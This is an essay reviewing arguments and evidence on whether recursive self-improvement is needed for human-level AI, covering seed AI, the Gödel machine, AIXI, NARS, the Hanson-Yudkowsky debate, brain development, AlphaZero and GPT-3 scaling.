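Yudkowsky never argued that recursive self-improvement is necessary for human-level general intelligence. In *Levels of Organization*, he argued mostly the reverse, that recursive self-improvement depends on first having some intelligence. He wrote that a seed AI does not avoid the problem of general intelligence by starting from an unintelligent core. It brings benefits only once there is some intelligence for it to use, and building even the crudest working mind would be "a heroic feat in itself". Recursive self-improvement follows from that achievement and is "not a cheap way to achieve AI". In the early stages, the programmers would do almost all the improving.

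One of his arguments even assumes that people could build human-level AI on their own, and it treats self-improvement as a likely consequence of that achievement rather than a requirement for it. If humans can build an AI and improve it until it is roughly their equal, he reasoned, it would be "the height of biological chauvinism" to claim that the AI could never learn to improve its own code, since people would already have solved that programming problem.

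Yudkowsky thought the best strategy was to aim for general cognition before expecting self-improvement to take off, but admitted that a process without general intelligence might in theory produce it, as evolution had. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) went further and advised designers, as a safety precaution, to assume that self-modifying systems could start an open-ended rise without general intelligence. He presented this as a worst case to prepare for rather than a prediction.

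His own guess in *Milestones* was that the AI would begin a rise needing little further human help after it had a humanlike kind of intelligence, but well before it was anyone's equal. Even so, he distinguished sufficient conditions from necessary ones. He said he knew how to do many things that should be *sufficient* for such a rise, but not whether they were *necessary*. (He was warning that the rise might start before the builders had finished copying what humans do.)

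Yudkowsky presented a seed AI as an easier and more probable route, and he thought better understanding had made it easier still. In a note added to *The Plan to Singularity*, he wrote that a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had supposed, so a small private team could perhaps manage without the open-source movement and new industry he had first thought necessary. This claim is about resources, so it bears only on whether recursive self-improvement is necessary in practice.

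Even as a claim about effort, it depends on how far below human level an AI's improvements could begin to sustain themselves, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had no idea where that point was. In what he called strong self-improvement, the results make the AI better at improving itself. This continues only if the improvements it can find at one level are enough to reach the next, where it can find more. In the simplest model, each improvement leads on average to *r* others of the same size. One improvement by the programmers is then worth two in the end if *r* is 0.5 and ten if *r* is 0.9, and there is no limit if *r* is 1 or more. Eurisko suggests that *r* was well below 1 for the programs of 1982. A seed AI would reach human level largely through its own improvements only if *r* rose to about 1 somewhere below that level.

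The plan's value also depends on how intelligent that first crude mind must be before it can help much. If people had to get most of the way to human intelligence themselves, self-improvement would save them only the last part of the work. Nobody built a seed AI to his specification, so the plan never produced evidence on this question.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist working in Switzerland, tackled a problem that had troubled Eurisko, namely how a program can know that a change to itself is an improvement. Eurisko relied on ratings, which its own heuristics could inflate. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003, relies on mathematical proof. The algorithm goes like this:

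1. The designers install a *solver*, which is any program that does the machine's ordinary work, and a *proof searcher*. They also supply axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its starting software, what they know about its surroundings, and the reward it should maximise.
2. The machine runs the solver and the proof searcher side by side.
3. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the software. A rewrite can replace any part, including the solver and the proof searcher. For each one, it looks for a proof, from the axioms, that making this change now will bring more expected reward than leaving the software alone and continuing to search.
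4. If it finds a proof, the machine makes the change at once. Otherwise the search goes on.

In symbols, the machine makes the rewrite only if it can prove that

U(rewrite now) > U(keep searching)

where U is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

This condition is stricter than requiring the new program to be better than the old one. Suppose a machine has 900 hours left and its solver earns 10 points an hour. A possible rewrite would earn 12 points an hour, partly by deleting the proof searcher to save time, which would prevent any further rewrites. Rewriting now would earn 900 × 12 = 10,800 points. But if the axioms also imply that another 100 hours of searching would turn up a program that earns 13 points an hour, waiting would earn 100 × 10 + 800 × 13 = 11,400, so the machine should wait. If the better program were 400 hours away, waiting would earn only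 400 × 10 + 500 × 13 = 10,500, and the machine should rewrite itself now. The value of waiting already includes every later rewrite the search might find. Schmidhuber could therefore argue that, if the axioms are true, any change the machine makes is the best available overall, and not just an immediate gain that prevents larger ones later.

Nobody has fully built a Gödel machine. It must prove that a rewrite is useful before making it, which makes the design safe but also impractical. Even short programs can have properties that are very hard to prove, and this proof must cover everything the machine will do for the rest of its life. Somebody would also have to write axioms for the machine's surroundings, which is possible for a chessboard, but nobody knows how to do it for a hospital ward. And by Gödel's theorem, which gave the machine its name, some true statements have no proof within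 a given set of axioms. The machine might therefore never make some useful rewrites because it couldn't prove that they were useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 uses tests instead of proofs.

The Gödel machine offers little support for the claim that self-improvement is necessary for human-level intelligence. The machine can start with any solver. A poor solver may stay poor for longer than the age of the universe while the searcher looks for its first proof, and a solver that people had already brought to human level would not need a rewrite to stay there. Schmidhuber showed how a machine could redesign itself without making mistakes, given true axioms, but not that redesign would bring it to human level in any useful time.

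### Two designs that keep the same learning method

The 2007 collection *Artificial General Intelligence* contains Schmidhuber's chapter on the Gödel machine and a version of Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization*. It also contains two designs for general intelligence in which the method of learning never changes, one by Marcus Hutter and one by Pei Wang.

Hutter, who worked at the same Swiss institute as Schmidhuber, first described his design, AIXI, in 2000. It is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. In each step the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward. It considers every program that could be generating what it observes, discards those that disagree with its experience so far, and gives each of the others the weight

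2^(−length of the program in bits)

It then chooses the action that leads to the highest total reward on average under these weights, assuming it will choose equally well in later steps.

The weights favor simple explanations. Suppose the agent has seen 0 and 1 alternate 50 times. A 10-bit program that alternates forever has a weight of 1/1,024. A 20-bit program that alternates 50 times and then prints only zeros fits just as well, but its weight is about one in a million, so the agent treats the first as 1,024 times as likely. (The program lengths are illustrative.) If zeros do follow, the agent rules out the first program and favors the second. The agent can learn any pattern that a computer could produce, from the rules of chess to French grammar, and its rule for learning and choosing never changes.

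AIXI can't be built. No computer can run through every possible program, or tell in general which of them will ever finish. Hutter also defined a version that a computer could run in principle, by limiting the programs to a length *l* and a running time *t*. Each step then takes time on the order of *t* × 2^*l*. For programs of 1,000 bits, about as long as this sentence, 2^*l* is roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros. (The visible universe contains something like a 1 followed by 80 zeros of atoms.)

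AIXI seems to count against the claim that recursive self-improvement is necessary in principle. Hall discussed Solomonoff's method of prediction, which AIXI builds on. Because no computer can carry out the method exactly, Hall called its completeness only suggestive, but he saw no barrier to better and better approximations. He also thought it ruled out any theorem that would stop learning machines at some fixed level. His view fits the argument from universal machines, which had already shown that a fixed program can do whatever a self-rewriting one can. Hutter specified a particular fixed method and showed how well it would do with unlimited computing power, but neither his result nor the universal-machine argument helps anyone with an ordinary computer.

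Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, started from the opposite end. He defined intelligence as the ability to adapt while knowing too little and having too little time and memory. On this view AIXI, with its unlimited resources, leaves out the very conditions that make intelligence necessary. His program NARS, short for Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, attaches two numbers to every belief. If *w* is the number of relevant observations and *w*⁺ is the number that support the belief, then

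frequency = *w*⁺ / *w*  and  confidence = *w* / (*w* + *k*)

where *k* is a constant, usually 1.

Suppose NARS has data on four swans, three of them white. Its belief that swans are white has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 4/5, or 0.8. After 16 more white swans, the frequency is 19/20, or 0.95, and the confidence is 20/21, or about 0.95. The confidence can never reach 1, so further evidence can always change a belief. NARS also prioritizes its beliefs and tasks, works on those that seem most urgent or useful, and forgets some of the rest.

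NARS learns only by changing its beliefs, tasks and priorities. The rules for combining evidence and drawing conclusions stay as Wang wrote them. His reason was that a system can change its rules of inference only by following further rules. Those rules are either fixed or need a third set to change them, and the series has to stop at something fixed. He therefore regarded complete self-modification as an illusion. He also thought that the human mind, though flexible, cannot change its own laws of thought.

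The regress argument is sound, but a fixed level doesn't prevent a great deal of redesign above it. Eurisko had a fixed core and still changed much of the way it searched, and a seed AI could keep one small rule and rewrite everything else. Wang's comparison with people is a stronger argument, because people can learn long division or the habit of checking a source without any change to whatever lets them learn at all. But NARS did not reach human level either, so in 2007 neither the self-rewriting approach nor the fixed one had produced a human-level system.

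### Building an equal and building something better

By then, critics had named the belief in unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". They cited decades of learning programs that had stalled at some disappointing level. Hall accepted this evidence but asked whether it applied to all possible programs.

Algebra makes his distinction between building an equal and improving without limit more precise. Let b(*a*) be the ability of the best machine that a designer of ability *a* can build, and let *h* be human ability. If people can build their equals but nothing better, then b(*h*) = *h*, and if each machine designs the next, every machine in the series has ability *h*. For ability to keep rising, b(*a*) must be greater than *a* at each new level. So someone could think that people will build human-level AI but that it will never improve itself much. Likewise, evidence that self-improving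 programs stall is not evidence that people can't build their equals.

Hall thought the series could rise, but he based this on the scientific community and evolution rather than on a single brilliant machine. He observed that chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, and that individual people stop improving as they age and get set in their ways. The scientific community can learn with no obvious upper limit, because when its members die or defend their favourite theories, others come along with different biases. Evolution, his other example, searches and builds on what it finds, much as AM did. If every such process had to stall as AM did, evolution would have stopped at single-celled life.

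A machine of average human ability might therefore be useless at improving itself. Hall thought early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", since automatic programming was among the least developed parts of AI. He expected faster computers to speed them up, perhaps a thousandfold in ten years, but suspected a sped-up average mind would simply do a lot of work. He thought unlimited improvement would have to wait for a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists.

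## 2008–2014: the comparison with the human brain

There was no human-level machine of either kind to study, so people arguing about AI kept returning to the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence. Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued about it most fully on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects their posts, along with a live debate from 2011 and some later essays.

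They used "foom" to mean an AI going from feeble to overwhelming within weeks or hours, and they disagreed mainly about whether one project could suddenly get far ahead of the rest of the world this way. But each of them also had to explain how people became so much more capable than chimpanzees, and those explanations bear directly on whether a mind has to redesign itself to reach human level.

### Brain circuits or accumulated culture

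Yudkowsky distinguished five levels of work that lead to a product such as a bridge. At each level, he compared a person with the kind of AI he expected.

| Level | In a person | In a self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever builds the thinking machinery | Natural selection | Programmers, and after some point the AI itself |
| The thinking machinery | Brain circuits | The AI's algorithms |
| Knowledge of how to find things out | Science, mathematics | Science, mathematics |
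| Knowledge | How gravity works | How gravity works |
| A particular problem | Design a bridge | Design a bridge, or a better memory algorithm |

Suppose someone asks the AI for a better algorithm than X for storing and recalling memories, which is a problem on the bottom row, like the bridge. If the AI's own memory runs on X, it can install the better algorithm in itself and so change the machinery near the top. People can't do this. As Yudkowsky wrote, "Inventing science is not rewriting your neural circuitry." A student can learn to remember a shopping list by picturing the items along a familiar street, but her brain still stores memories in the same way as before.

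He thought people underrated the brain's circuits because nobody can observe their own. He suggested looking at a chimpanzee to see what different circuits do. He also pointed to the AI programs of earlier decades. Researchers had typed large numbers of facts into them, but he thought the facts were almost useless without the machinery to use them.

Hanson gave culture most of the credit for humans' lead over other primates. His clearest statement came in July 2011, just after he and Yudkowsky had debated at the trading firm Jane Street. (The audience favored Yudkowsky 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson 33 to 32 after it, with 20 fewer people willing to take a side.) Hanson argued that people got ahead by accumulating insights and passing them on. Language made human culture more precise and easier to transmit, while free hands and wide ranges gave people more use for it. Chimpanzees have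 some culture, but he thought culture brings only minor benefits until a species crosses a threshold of having enough features to support it, so small differences between brains could produce enormous differences between species.

A toy calculation shows how this could work. Suppose each generation of a group keeps a fraction *p* of the skills it inherits and invents *a* new ones. Its stock of skills K changes from one generation to the next as

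K(next) = *p* × K + *a*

and settles at *a*/(1 − *p*). If each generation invents one skill, a group that keeps half of what it inherits ends up with 2 skills, one that keeps 90% with 10, and one that keeps 99% with 100. The last group is no more inventive than the first. It copies about twice as well, and has fifty times as many skills. If old skills also help people invent new ones, the stock can grow without limit once the gains exceed the losses.

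At Jane Street, Yudkowsky compared intelligence to a car, a machine with parts and a function. Hanson compared it to New York, which is a good city because of thousands of small things that a visitor couldn't see in any one place.

### What chimpanzees and explorers suggest

Anthropologists have since made Hanson's case in more detail than he did. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue in *The cultural niche* (2011) that people spread across the globe over the last 60,000 years through social learning, because no individual is clever enough to work out everything needed to live in even one habitat.

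Robert Burke and William Wills, for example, ran out of supplies while exploring the Australian interior in 1860–61. They made cakes from the spores of a fern called nardoo, which they had seen the local Yandruwandha people eat. The explorers had human brains just as the Yandruwandha did, but they didn't know all the steps that made nardoo safe and nourishing. Both men died while eating large amounts of it. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

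Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, apply the same reasoning to invention. They attribute new ideas to large networks of people who learn from one another, rather than to a talented few.

Experiments with apes support both sides. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to more than a hundred chimpanzees and about as many two-year-old children. The two groups did about equally well on problems of space, quantity and cause. But on tests of the skills that transmit culture (social learning, communication and reading intentions), the children got about three-quarters right and the chimpanzees about a third.

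But access to culture is not enough without the right brain. Around 1950, Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki at home like a child, and after six years she could say about four words. Apes have poor control of their voices, so this was not a fair test of language. Later apes learned a hundred or more signs but very little grammar, and none came near an ordinary five-year-old. Hanson's explanation for why chimpanzees don't fit into human society was that most animals, however clever, refuse to take orders, but that doesn't explain much about an animal raised by people from infancy.

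Hanson can accept this evidence if the differences between the brains are modest. In a later list of reasons, which Luke Muehlhauser quotes, he added that whatever first set humans apart let them innovate faster but did not directly make them perform better. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that several modest improvements to the brain seemed to have made language and cultural evolution possible. He also said that evidence of an important difference in architecture between human and other primate brains could change his mind.

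Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed that individuals work with the brain they are given, and neither account requires the learner to redesign itself. If Yudkowsky was right about circuits, an AI's builders have to supply very good machinery, which can then learn as we do. The machinery may be less remarkable if Hanson was right about culture, but the AI then has to take in a vast amount of what others have found out.

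### Why useful is not the same as necessary

Someone on an internet forum asked why an AI would need billions of successive self-modifications when humans don't. One person replied that an AI could easily change its own code, whereas people can't access theirs. The questioner pointed out that this explains why an AI could modify itself but not why it would need to.

A longer reply argued that an AGI with no need to modify itself would have to be perfect already, or so nearly perfect that the difference couldn't matter. Practically no software is perfect, so the first AGI would need changes. People might make them at first, but once the machine was well ahead of its makers, leaving the work to them would make no sense. It would then have to modify itself often. The writer allowed exceptions if human intelligence is already close to ideal, or if people build something close to ideal at the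 first attempt.

This argument uses "need" in two senses. Anything imperfect can be improved, but it needs improvement only if it falls short of some standard. For human-level AGI, the standard is human intelligence. People forget names and misjudge odds, so a system can reach that level without being perfect.

The reply better supports a different conclusion, that a machine meant to go far *beyond* people would eventually have to take over its own improvement. It would already have reached human level by then, and the writer had allowed that people could make the changes up to that point. Self-modification could still be necessary in practice, but that depends on how difficult the other routes are, not on whether the machine is perfect.

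### How much a human brain changes

The argument from humans rests on the premise that people don't enlarge their brains or redesign how they learn. But brains do change, and some of the changes are large.

The usual figure for an adult human brain is 86 billion neurons. It comes from Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, who in 2009 liquefied the brains of four men and counted the cell nuclei in samples. Four brains are too few for a precise average. Herculano-Houzel has estimated that a chimpanzee has about 28 billion neurons.

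A newborn's brain is a little over a third of its adult size. Rebecca Knickmeyer and colleagues found in 2008 that it roughly doubles in the first year and grows by about another 15% in the second. The cerebral cortex has nearly all its neurons at birth, so most of its later growth consists of longer branches, more connections, supporting cells and insulation. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, keeps adding neurons for months. In 2022 Richard Bethlehem and colleagues combined more than 120,000 brain scans from before birth to age 100. They found that the volume of grey matter, which contains most of the neurons' cell bodies, peaks shortly before age six, and that of white matter, the wiring between regions, at about 29.

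Evolution enlarged the brain by a similar factor, but much more slowly. About three million years ago, *Australopithecus afarensis*, the species of the fossil Lucy, had a brain of roughly 450 cubic centimetres, compared with about 1,350 for ours. Spread evenly over some 120,000 generations, the increase comes to 7.5 cubic millimetres per generation, less than the volume of a grain of rice. Thomas Püschel and colleagues concluded in 2024 that most of the brain growth in our lineage happened gradually within species rather than in jumps between species.

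In 2008 Yudkowsky repeated his estimate that the human prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead, is six times the size expected in a primate with our body, and he put the whole brain at three times the expected size. In 2016 Mariana Gabi and colleagues reported that the prefrontal cortex contains about 8% of the neurons in the cortex in both humans and other primates. This doesn't strictly contradict Yudkowsky, who was comparing size with body size, but it suggests that the human brain is mainly an enlarged primate brain, as Hanson would expect.

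Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether adults grow new neurons. In 2013 Kirsty Spalding and colleagues used radioactive carbon from nuclear bomb tests to date the cells of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that is essential for forming new memories, and estimated that each of the two hippocampi gains about 700 neurons a day. In 2018 Shawn Sorrells and colleagues looked for young neurons there in adults and found none. In 2025 Ionut Dumitru, Jonas Frisén and colleagues found dividing precursor cells, which give rise to neurons, in the hippocampus of some adults. This is good evidence that adults do grow new neurons, though apparently not all to the same extent. Even at the rate Spalding estimated, fifty years of growth would produce about 26 million neurons, or 0.03% of the brain's total, and many of those only replace neurons that die.

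Training can change the brain as well. To get a licence, London taxi drivers spend three or four years memorising some 25,000 streets. Katherine Woollett and Eleanor Maguire scanned 79 trainees at the start, and again after they had qualified or failed. The 39 who qualified had gained grey matter at the back of the hippocampus. The trainees who failed and came back for a second scan had not, and neither had a comparison group of people who never trained. But the newly qualified drivers also did worse than the others at remembering a complicated drawing, so the gain may have weakened another kind of memory. The drivers were trying to learn the streets, and did not choose where in the brain the change would happen or what form it would take.

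Brain size also explains little of the difference in intelligence test scores between adults. In a 2015 review of studies covering more than 8,000 people, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and scores, so brain size accounts for about 6% of the variation (0.24 squared). On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average would score 3.6 points higher on average. Men's brains are about a tenth larger than women's, but the two groups' average scores hardly differ.

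When an adult learns Portuguese or tax law, the total size of the brain barely changes. Most of the change is in the strength and pattern of connections between existing neurons, which is much closer to adjusting a network's weights than to enlarging it. Size matters more across species, and we shouldn't expect a brain with a tenth as many neurons to do as well as ours.

### Childhood growth

A critic could fairly reply that the brain isn't a machine of fixed size, since it nearly triples in size after birth. Its capacity grows a lot in early childhood, and how it learns also changes. A baby born with dense cataracts may never see normally unless surgeons remove them in the first few months, because the visual part of the brain adapts much more easily then than later.

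The child doesn't design these changes in its brain, though. Genes largely set the timetable, and experience fills in the details. An engineer could write the same kind of timetable into a program in advance, for instance by having it add a set number of connections in the first month and learn more slowly after the tenth. The program would grow and its learning would change, but it would not have redesigned itself.

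The engineer could also build the network at its full adult size from the start, unless growing helps a mind to learn. In 1993 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman reported that it might. His small network learned the grammar of artificial sentences only if he started it on simple ones or gave it a short memory that lengthened during training. But when Douglas Rohde and David Plaut repeated the work in 1999, networks that had full memory and the full range of sentences from the start did at least as well.

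A child's ability doesn't simply track the growth of the brain. Peter Huttenlocher counted the connections between neurons in part of the frontal cortex and found them about 50% denser at the age of one or two than in adults. Children lose many of these connections while learning to read, argue and do algebra. The human example shows that a learner doesn't have to decide how it grows. It can't prove that a network that never grows would do as well, because every adult brain went through a period of growth.

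### Evolution as the designer

Another objection is that, although no individual redesigns their own brain, natural selection revised the brain over hundreds of millions of years before it could learn to be an engineer's. If the human design needed so much revision, a machine's design may need a lot too.

That seems right, but it doesn't mean the machine has to do the revising itself. Natural selection gave Lucy's descendants larger brains than hers, and engineers can take over that role for machines, as Turing proposed for his child machine.

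Yudkowsky's own account of evolution supports the reply. He treated natural selection as a search of roughly constant efficiency that tries small changes near the current design, without insight. He pointed out that this search is not recursive, because an animal with a better brain doesn't make natural selection any better at designing brains. He also saw no sign that the search had slowed on the way to humans. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky concluded that a recursive process might go very fast, but his account also implies that the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence did so without recursive self-improvement.

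Culture may have affected the evolutionary search, however. Joseph Henrich has suggested that skills such as cooking and toolmaking favoured people with bigger brains who were better at learning from others, and that their descendants then developed more skills. If so, the products of human brains helped to shape later human brains. This would be a kind of feedback loop, though an undirected one that took hundreds of thousands of years. Henrich regards parts of this history as speculative.

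The larger difficulty is that evolution had a whole planet and billions of years, and its success doesn't tell us how likely success was. In a 2012 paper, Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts for the 2008 debate, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a selection effect. Suppose intelligent life evolves on only one suitable planet in a trillion. The inhabitants of that planet will still see that evolution produced them, just as we do. They can conclude that this is possible, but not that it is easy. Shulman and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that depends less on our own existence. Crows and octopuses, for example, developed impressive problem-solving separately from primates, so at least some of the steps toward human intelligence may not be very rare, though neither animal reached human level.

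### Writing, tools and other people

Writing and computers also add to people's abilities, as in Turing's example of pencil and paper, so perhaps humans do enlarge themselves after all.

Writing is about 5,000 years old, and people with bodies like ours have existed for around 300,000, so for more than 98% of that time everyone was generally intelligent without it. Human brains were also able to learn to read without having evolved for it. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues found in 2010 that people who first learned to read as adults had developed much the same specialised response to written words, in the same part of the visual cortex, as people who had learned as children.

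People have long used tools to make better tools, but this loop hasn't taken off in the way Yudkowsky expected AI to. Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to improve its own tools for making tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people had seen any of them. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at making tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Yudkowsky thought the loop wasn't recursive enough, because the tools didn't change the engineers' brains.

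*Recursive improvement* can mean any of these things. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might advance from human level to superintelligence, distinguishes three kinds by analogy with human history.

| Kind | What improves | In humans | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | The design itself | Very slow, through natural selection | Potentially fast, by editing code and hardware designs |
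| Memetic | The stock of reusable results, such as proofs, tools and textbooks | A main source of recent progress | Saved notes, generated data, training of later models |
| Cooperative | The division of labour | The other main source of recent progress | Mostly many copies working in parallel, so far |

As an example of the cooperative kind, Genewein and colleagues observe that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to hunt or farm for his food, even with every physics book available. Specialisation frees up time and resources that people can reinvest in further specialisation.

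Humans lack the fast genetic kind of self-improvement, and the other two kinds account for most of their improvement in recent history. Genewein and colleagues think the balance could be different for AI, because AI systems have quick and detailed access to their own code. This is a reason to think redesign might be more useful to machines than it has been to humans, but it does not make redesign necessary.

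Their wide definition creates a problem for the argument from humans. If recursive self-improvement includes building up culture, then our ancestors did it, and modern people depend on the results. An adult who had grown up without any culture would fail most tests of AGI. So someone could claim that human-level ability requires recursive improvement through culture, and no example from human history would refute them.

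But a child doesn't have to repeat the process. She learns in a few years the arithmetic that other people took thousands of years to discover. She learns it with the brain she already has, and she doesn't need to improve arithmetic to use it. A machine can start from the same knowledge, because people have written so much of it down. The weaker claim that somebody had to accumulate this knowledge is true, but the machine doesn't have to be the one who does it.

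A machine can also build up knowledge of its own while its design stays the same. Genewein and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself and training on the results. As it improved, its games became better training material. It went far past the best human players without changing its architecture or its learning method. Board games have exact rules and a clear winner, so this doesn't show that the same loop would work for law or parenting.

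*Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea* (2026), a blog post made up largely of answers from Anthropic's language model Claude, uses human history to argue against self-redesign. In this account, people became more capable by moving mental work into writing, arithmetic and computers, and never by inspecting their own neurons. This agrees with Hanson, but the post also claims that a system can't redesign itself from real understanding, because it would have to see itself from outside, which Gödel's theorem supposedly rules out.

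Gödel's theorem does not rule out self-improvement. It limits what a system can prove, but a system can find and test a useful change without proving everything about itself. The system could also experiment on a copy of itself. Studying a brain from outside is not much of an advantage, since scientists still do not understand how rabbit brains work.

### When the starting design is too poor

The hardest objection to answer is that a machine may start with a worse design than a newborn baby's. The argument from humans implies that at least one machine design can reach human level by learning, but not that we already have such a design.

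The chimpanzee Viki shows that a fixed design can have a ceiling below human level, even if not every fixed design does. Her brain had the same kinds of cell as ours, and it could learn. She had human food, human company and years of patient teaching, but she never came close to human level. An engineer whose program stops improving can't tell from the example of the human brain whether the program needs more training or will never reach human level.

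The human genome gives a rough idea of how large the missing design might be. It has about three billion letters, each one of four possible letters and so carrying two bits, which makes about 750 megabytes in total, roughly the capacity of a CD-ROM. The inherited instructions for building and running a brain must fit within that, along with those for the rest of the body. The genome is not quite everything a person inherits, because a fertilised egg also contains machinery for reading it. Even a design this small can be very hard to find, and we can't work out from its size how long people would have to search.

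The comparison with animals suggests a difficulty for the seed AI plan, because the minds that most need a redesign may be the least able to carry one out. Viki would have gained more than her keepers from a better brain, but she could not have designed one. A machine with the sense for code that Yudkowsky proposed might be able to redesign itself. Otherwise, people would have to do the early redesigns.

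The human example is therefore strong evidence against the claim that self-redesign is necessary in principle, but it doesn't show that a particular machine design is good enough. To find out, someone has to build the machine, train it and test what it can do.

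## 2015–2022: broad ability from training run by people

In 2008, the only examples of broad ability that Yudkowsky and Hanson could discuss were brains. By 2020 there were also machines, and the ones that changed people's minds came from deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Engineers chose each network's size and layout, and a procedure outside the network set its weights, so the networks did not redesign themselves.

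### How training changes a network

The rule that adjusts the weights is usually gradient descent:

w(new) = w − η × (slope of the error as w changes)

where *w* is any one of the weights and η, the learning rate, is a small number. Suppose a network has a single weight of 2, which it multiplies by its input. For an input of 3 the output is 6, but the right answer is 9. If the engineers measure error by squaring the difference, the error is 9 and its slope is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. With η = 0.01, the weight rises to 2.18 and the output to 6.54, which is slightly less wrong. In a real network, the procedure does this for millions or billions of weights at once.

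The rule gives the network no way to change its learning rate, error measure or layout, so the network learns within a fixed design.

### AlphaZero

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. It had started by imitating human games. AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind announced in December 2017, started with only the rules and random weights. The loop goes like this:

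1. The network looks at a position, gives each legal move a probability, and estimates who will win.
2. A search procedure, which people wrote, uses those numbers to explore 800 continuations, and spends more of them on moves that look promising.
3. The program picks a move according to how often the search explored it, and plays both sides until the game ends.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce this error, along with a small penalty on large weights:

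(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here *z* is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and *v* is the network's estimate of it. For each move, *π* is the share of the search it received and *p* is the probability the network gave it.

If the network gives a knight sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search finds that it works and tries it in 400 of its 800 continuations, the target for that move becomes 50%. In later games the network will suggest similar sacrifices sooner, so the search will start from better guesses and produce better targets.

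Each gain helps with the next one, which sounds recursive, but the layout, the search and the update rule stayed the same throughout, apart from a few settings that followed a preset schedule.

AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training on thousands of Google's specialised chips. It took about 30 hours to pass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, puts AlphaZero first as a warning to anyone who expects a machine to pause at human level. AlphaZero's training method was fairly general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that played chess could not play Go.

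### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI's language models were the other way round, with one network doing many things, often badly. GPT-2 came out in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Their layouts were nearly the same, and most of the difference in size comes down to two numbers that engineers chose. In a network of this type, the number of weights is roughly

12 × layers × width²

where the width is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token as it passes through a layer.

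| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 96 |
| Width | 1,600 | 12,288 |
| Weights, by the formula | 1.47 billion | 174 billion |
| Text it can read at once | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |

Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI trained eight networks of different sizes for the GPT-3 paper, the largest with 175 billion weights. They tested the networks by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, without changing the weights further. The 13-billion-weight network got only about half of the two-digit sums right, while the largest got all of them, 80% of the three-digit sums and about 10% of the five-digit sums. The largest could also translate, answer quiz questions and write short news stories that readers could barely tell from human ones, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token.

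The move from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was capacity growth, or something close to it, though OpenAI's engineers trained a new, larger network from scratch instead of adding to the old one. People decided to do this and had a good idea of what they would get. Earlier in 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had found that a model's prediction error falls in proportion to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of weights, provided that the training text and computing power keep up. GPT-3 had 117 times as many weights as GPT-2, which should cut the error by about 30%.

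The training text matters for Hanson's side of the 2008 debate. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), Ngo argued that chimpanzees evolved without a culture that accumulates, so selection did little to make them good at developing technology. AI systems train on human culture, including language, from the beginning. He therefore didn't expect later systems to make the kind of large leap our ancestors made by acquiring culture.

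### A name for powerful AI that leaves itself alone

By the mid-2010s Yudkowsky had a category for this kind of machine on Arbital, an explanatory website he was a main contributor to. *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes a scenario in which the first AI powerful enough to change the course of events runs on algorithms that people understand and does not extensively modify itself. Its advantage might simply be a very large cluster of computers. In the example, the AI works out how proteins fold and builds nanotechnology, while its builders watch it continuously and keep it from improving itself. The scenario also excludes creating other agents, so the AI cannot build a successor either.

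This category shows that Yudkowsky considered self-improvement optional even for very powerful systems. It is not quite a claim about human-level AGI, because an AI in the category would not have to match people at everything. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls general intelligence and self-improvement "conceptually distinct", and treats it as unproven that self-improvement requires even a basic form of general intelligence.

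Part of the example came true in 2020, when DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods, without redesigning itself. It is less clear whether AlphaFold 2 belongs in the category, because deep learning fits the "non-self-improving" half of the name much better than the "known-algorithm" half. Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology* requires that we "know and understand all the component algorithms". People understand gradient descent, but they can't read off what procedures it has stored in a network's weights.

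### Had Yudkowsky put too much weight on self-improvement?

In 2021, in one of a series of published conversations, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Yudkowsky that his early writings had relied too much on one powerful abstraction and considered too little how messy such abstractions become in the real world. Ngo was persuaded by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, who expected a lot of progress in AI before any takeoff driven by recursive self-improvement.

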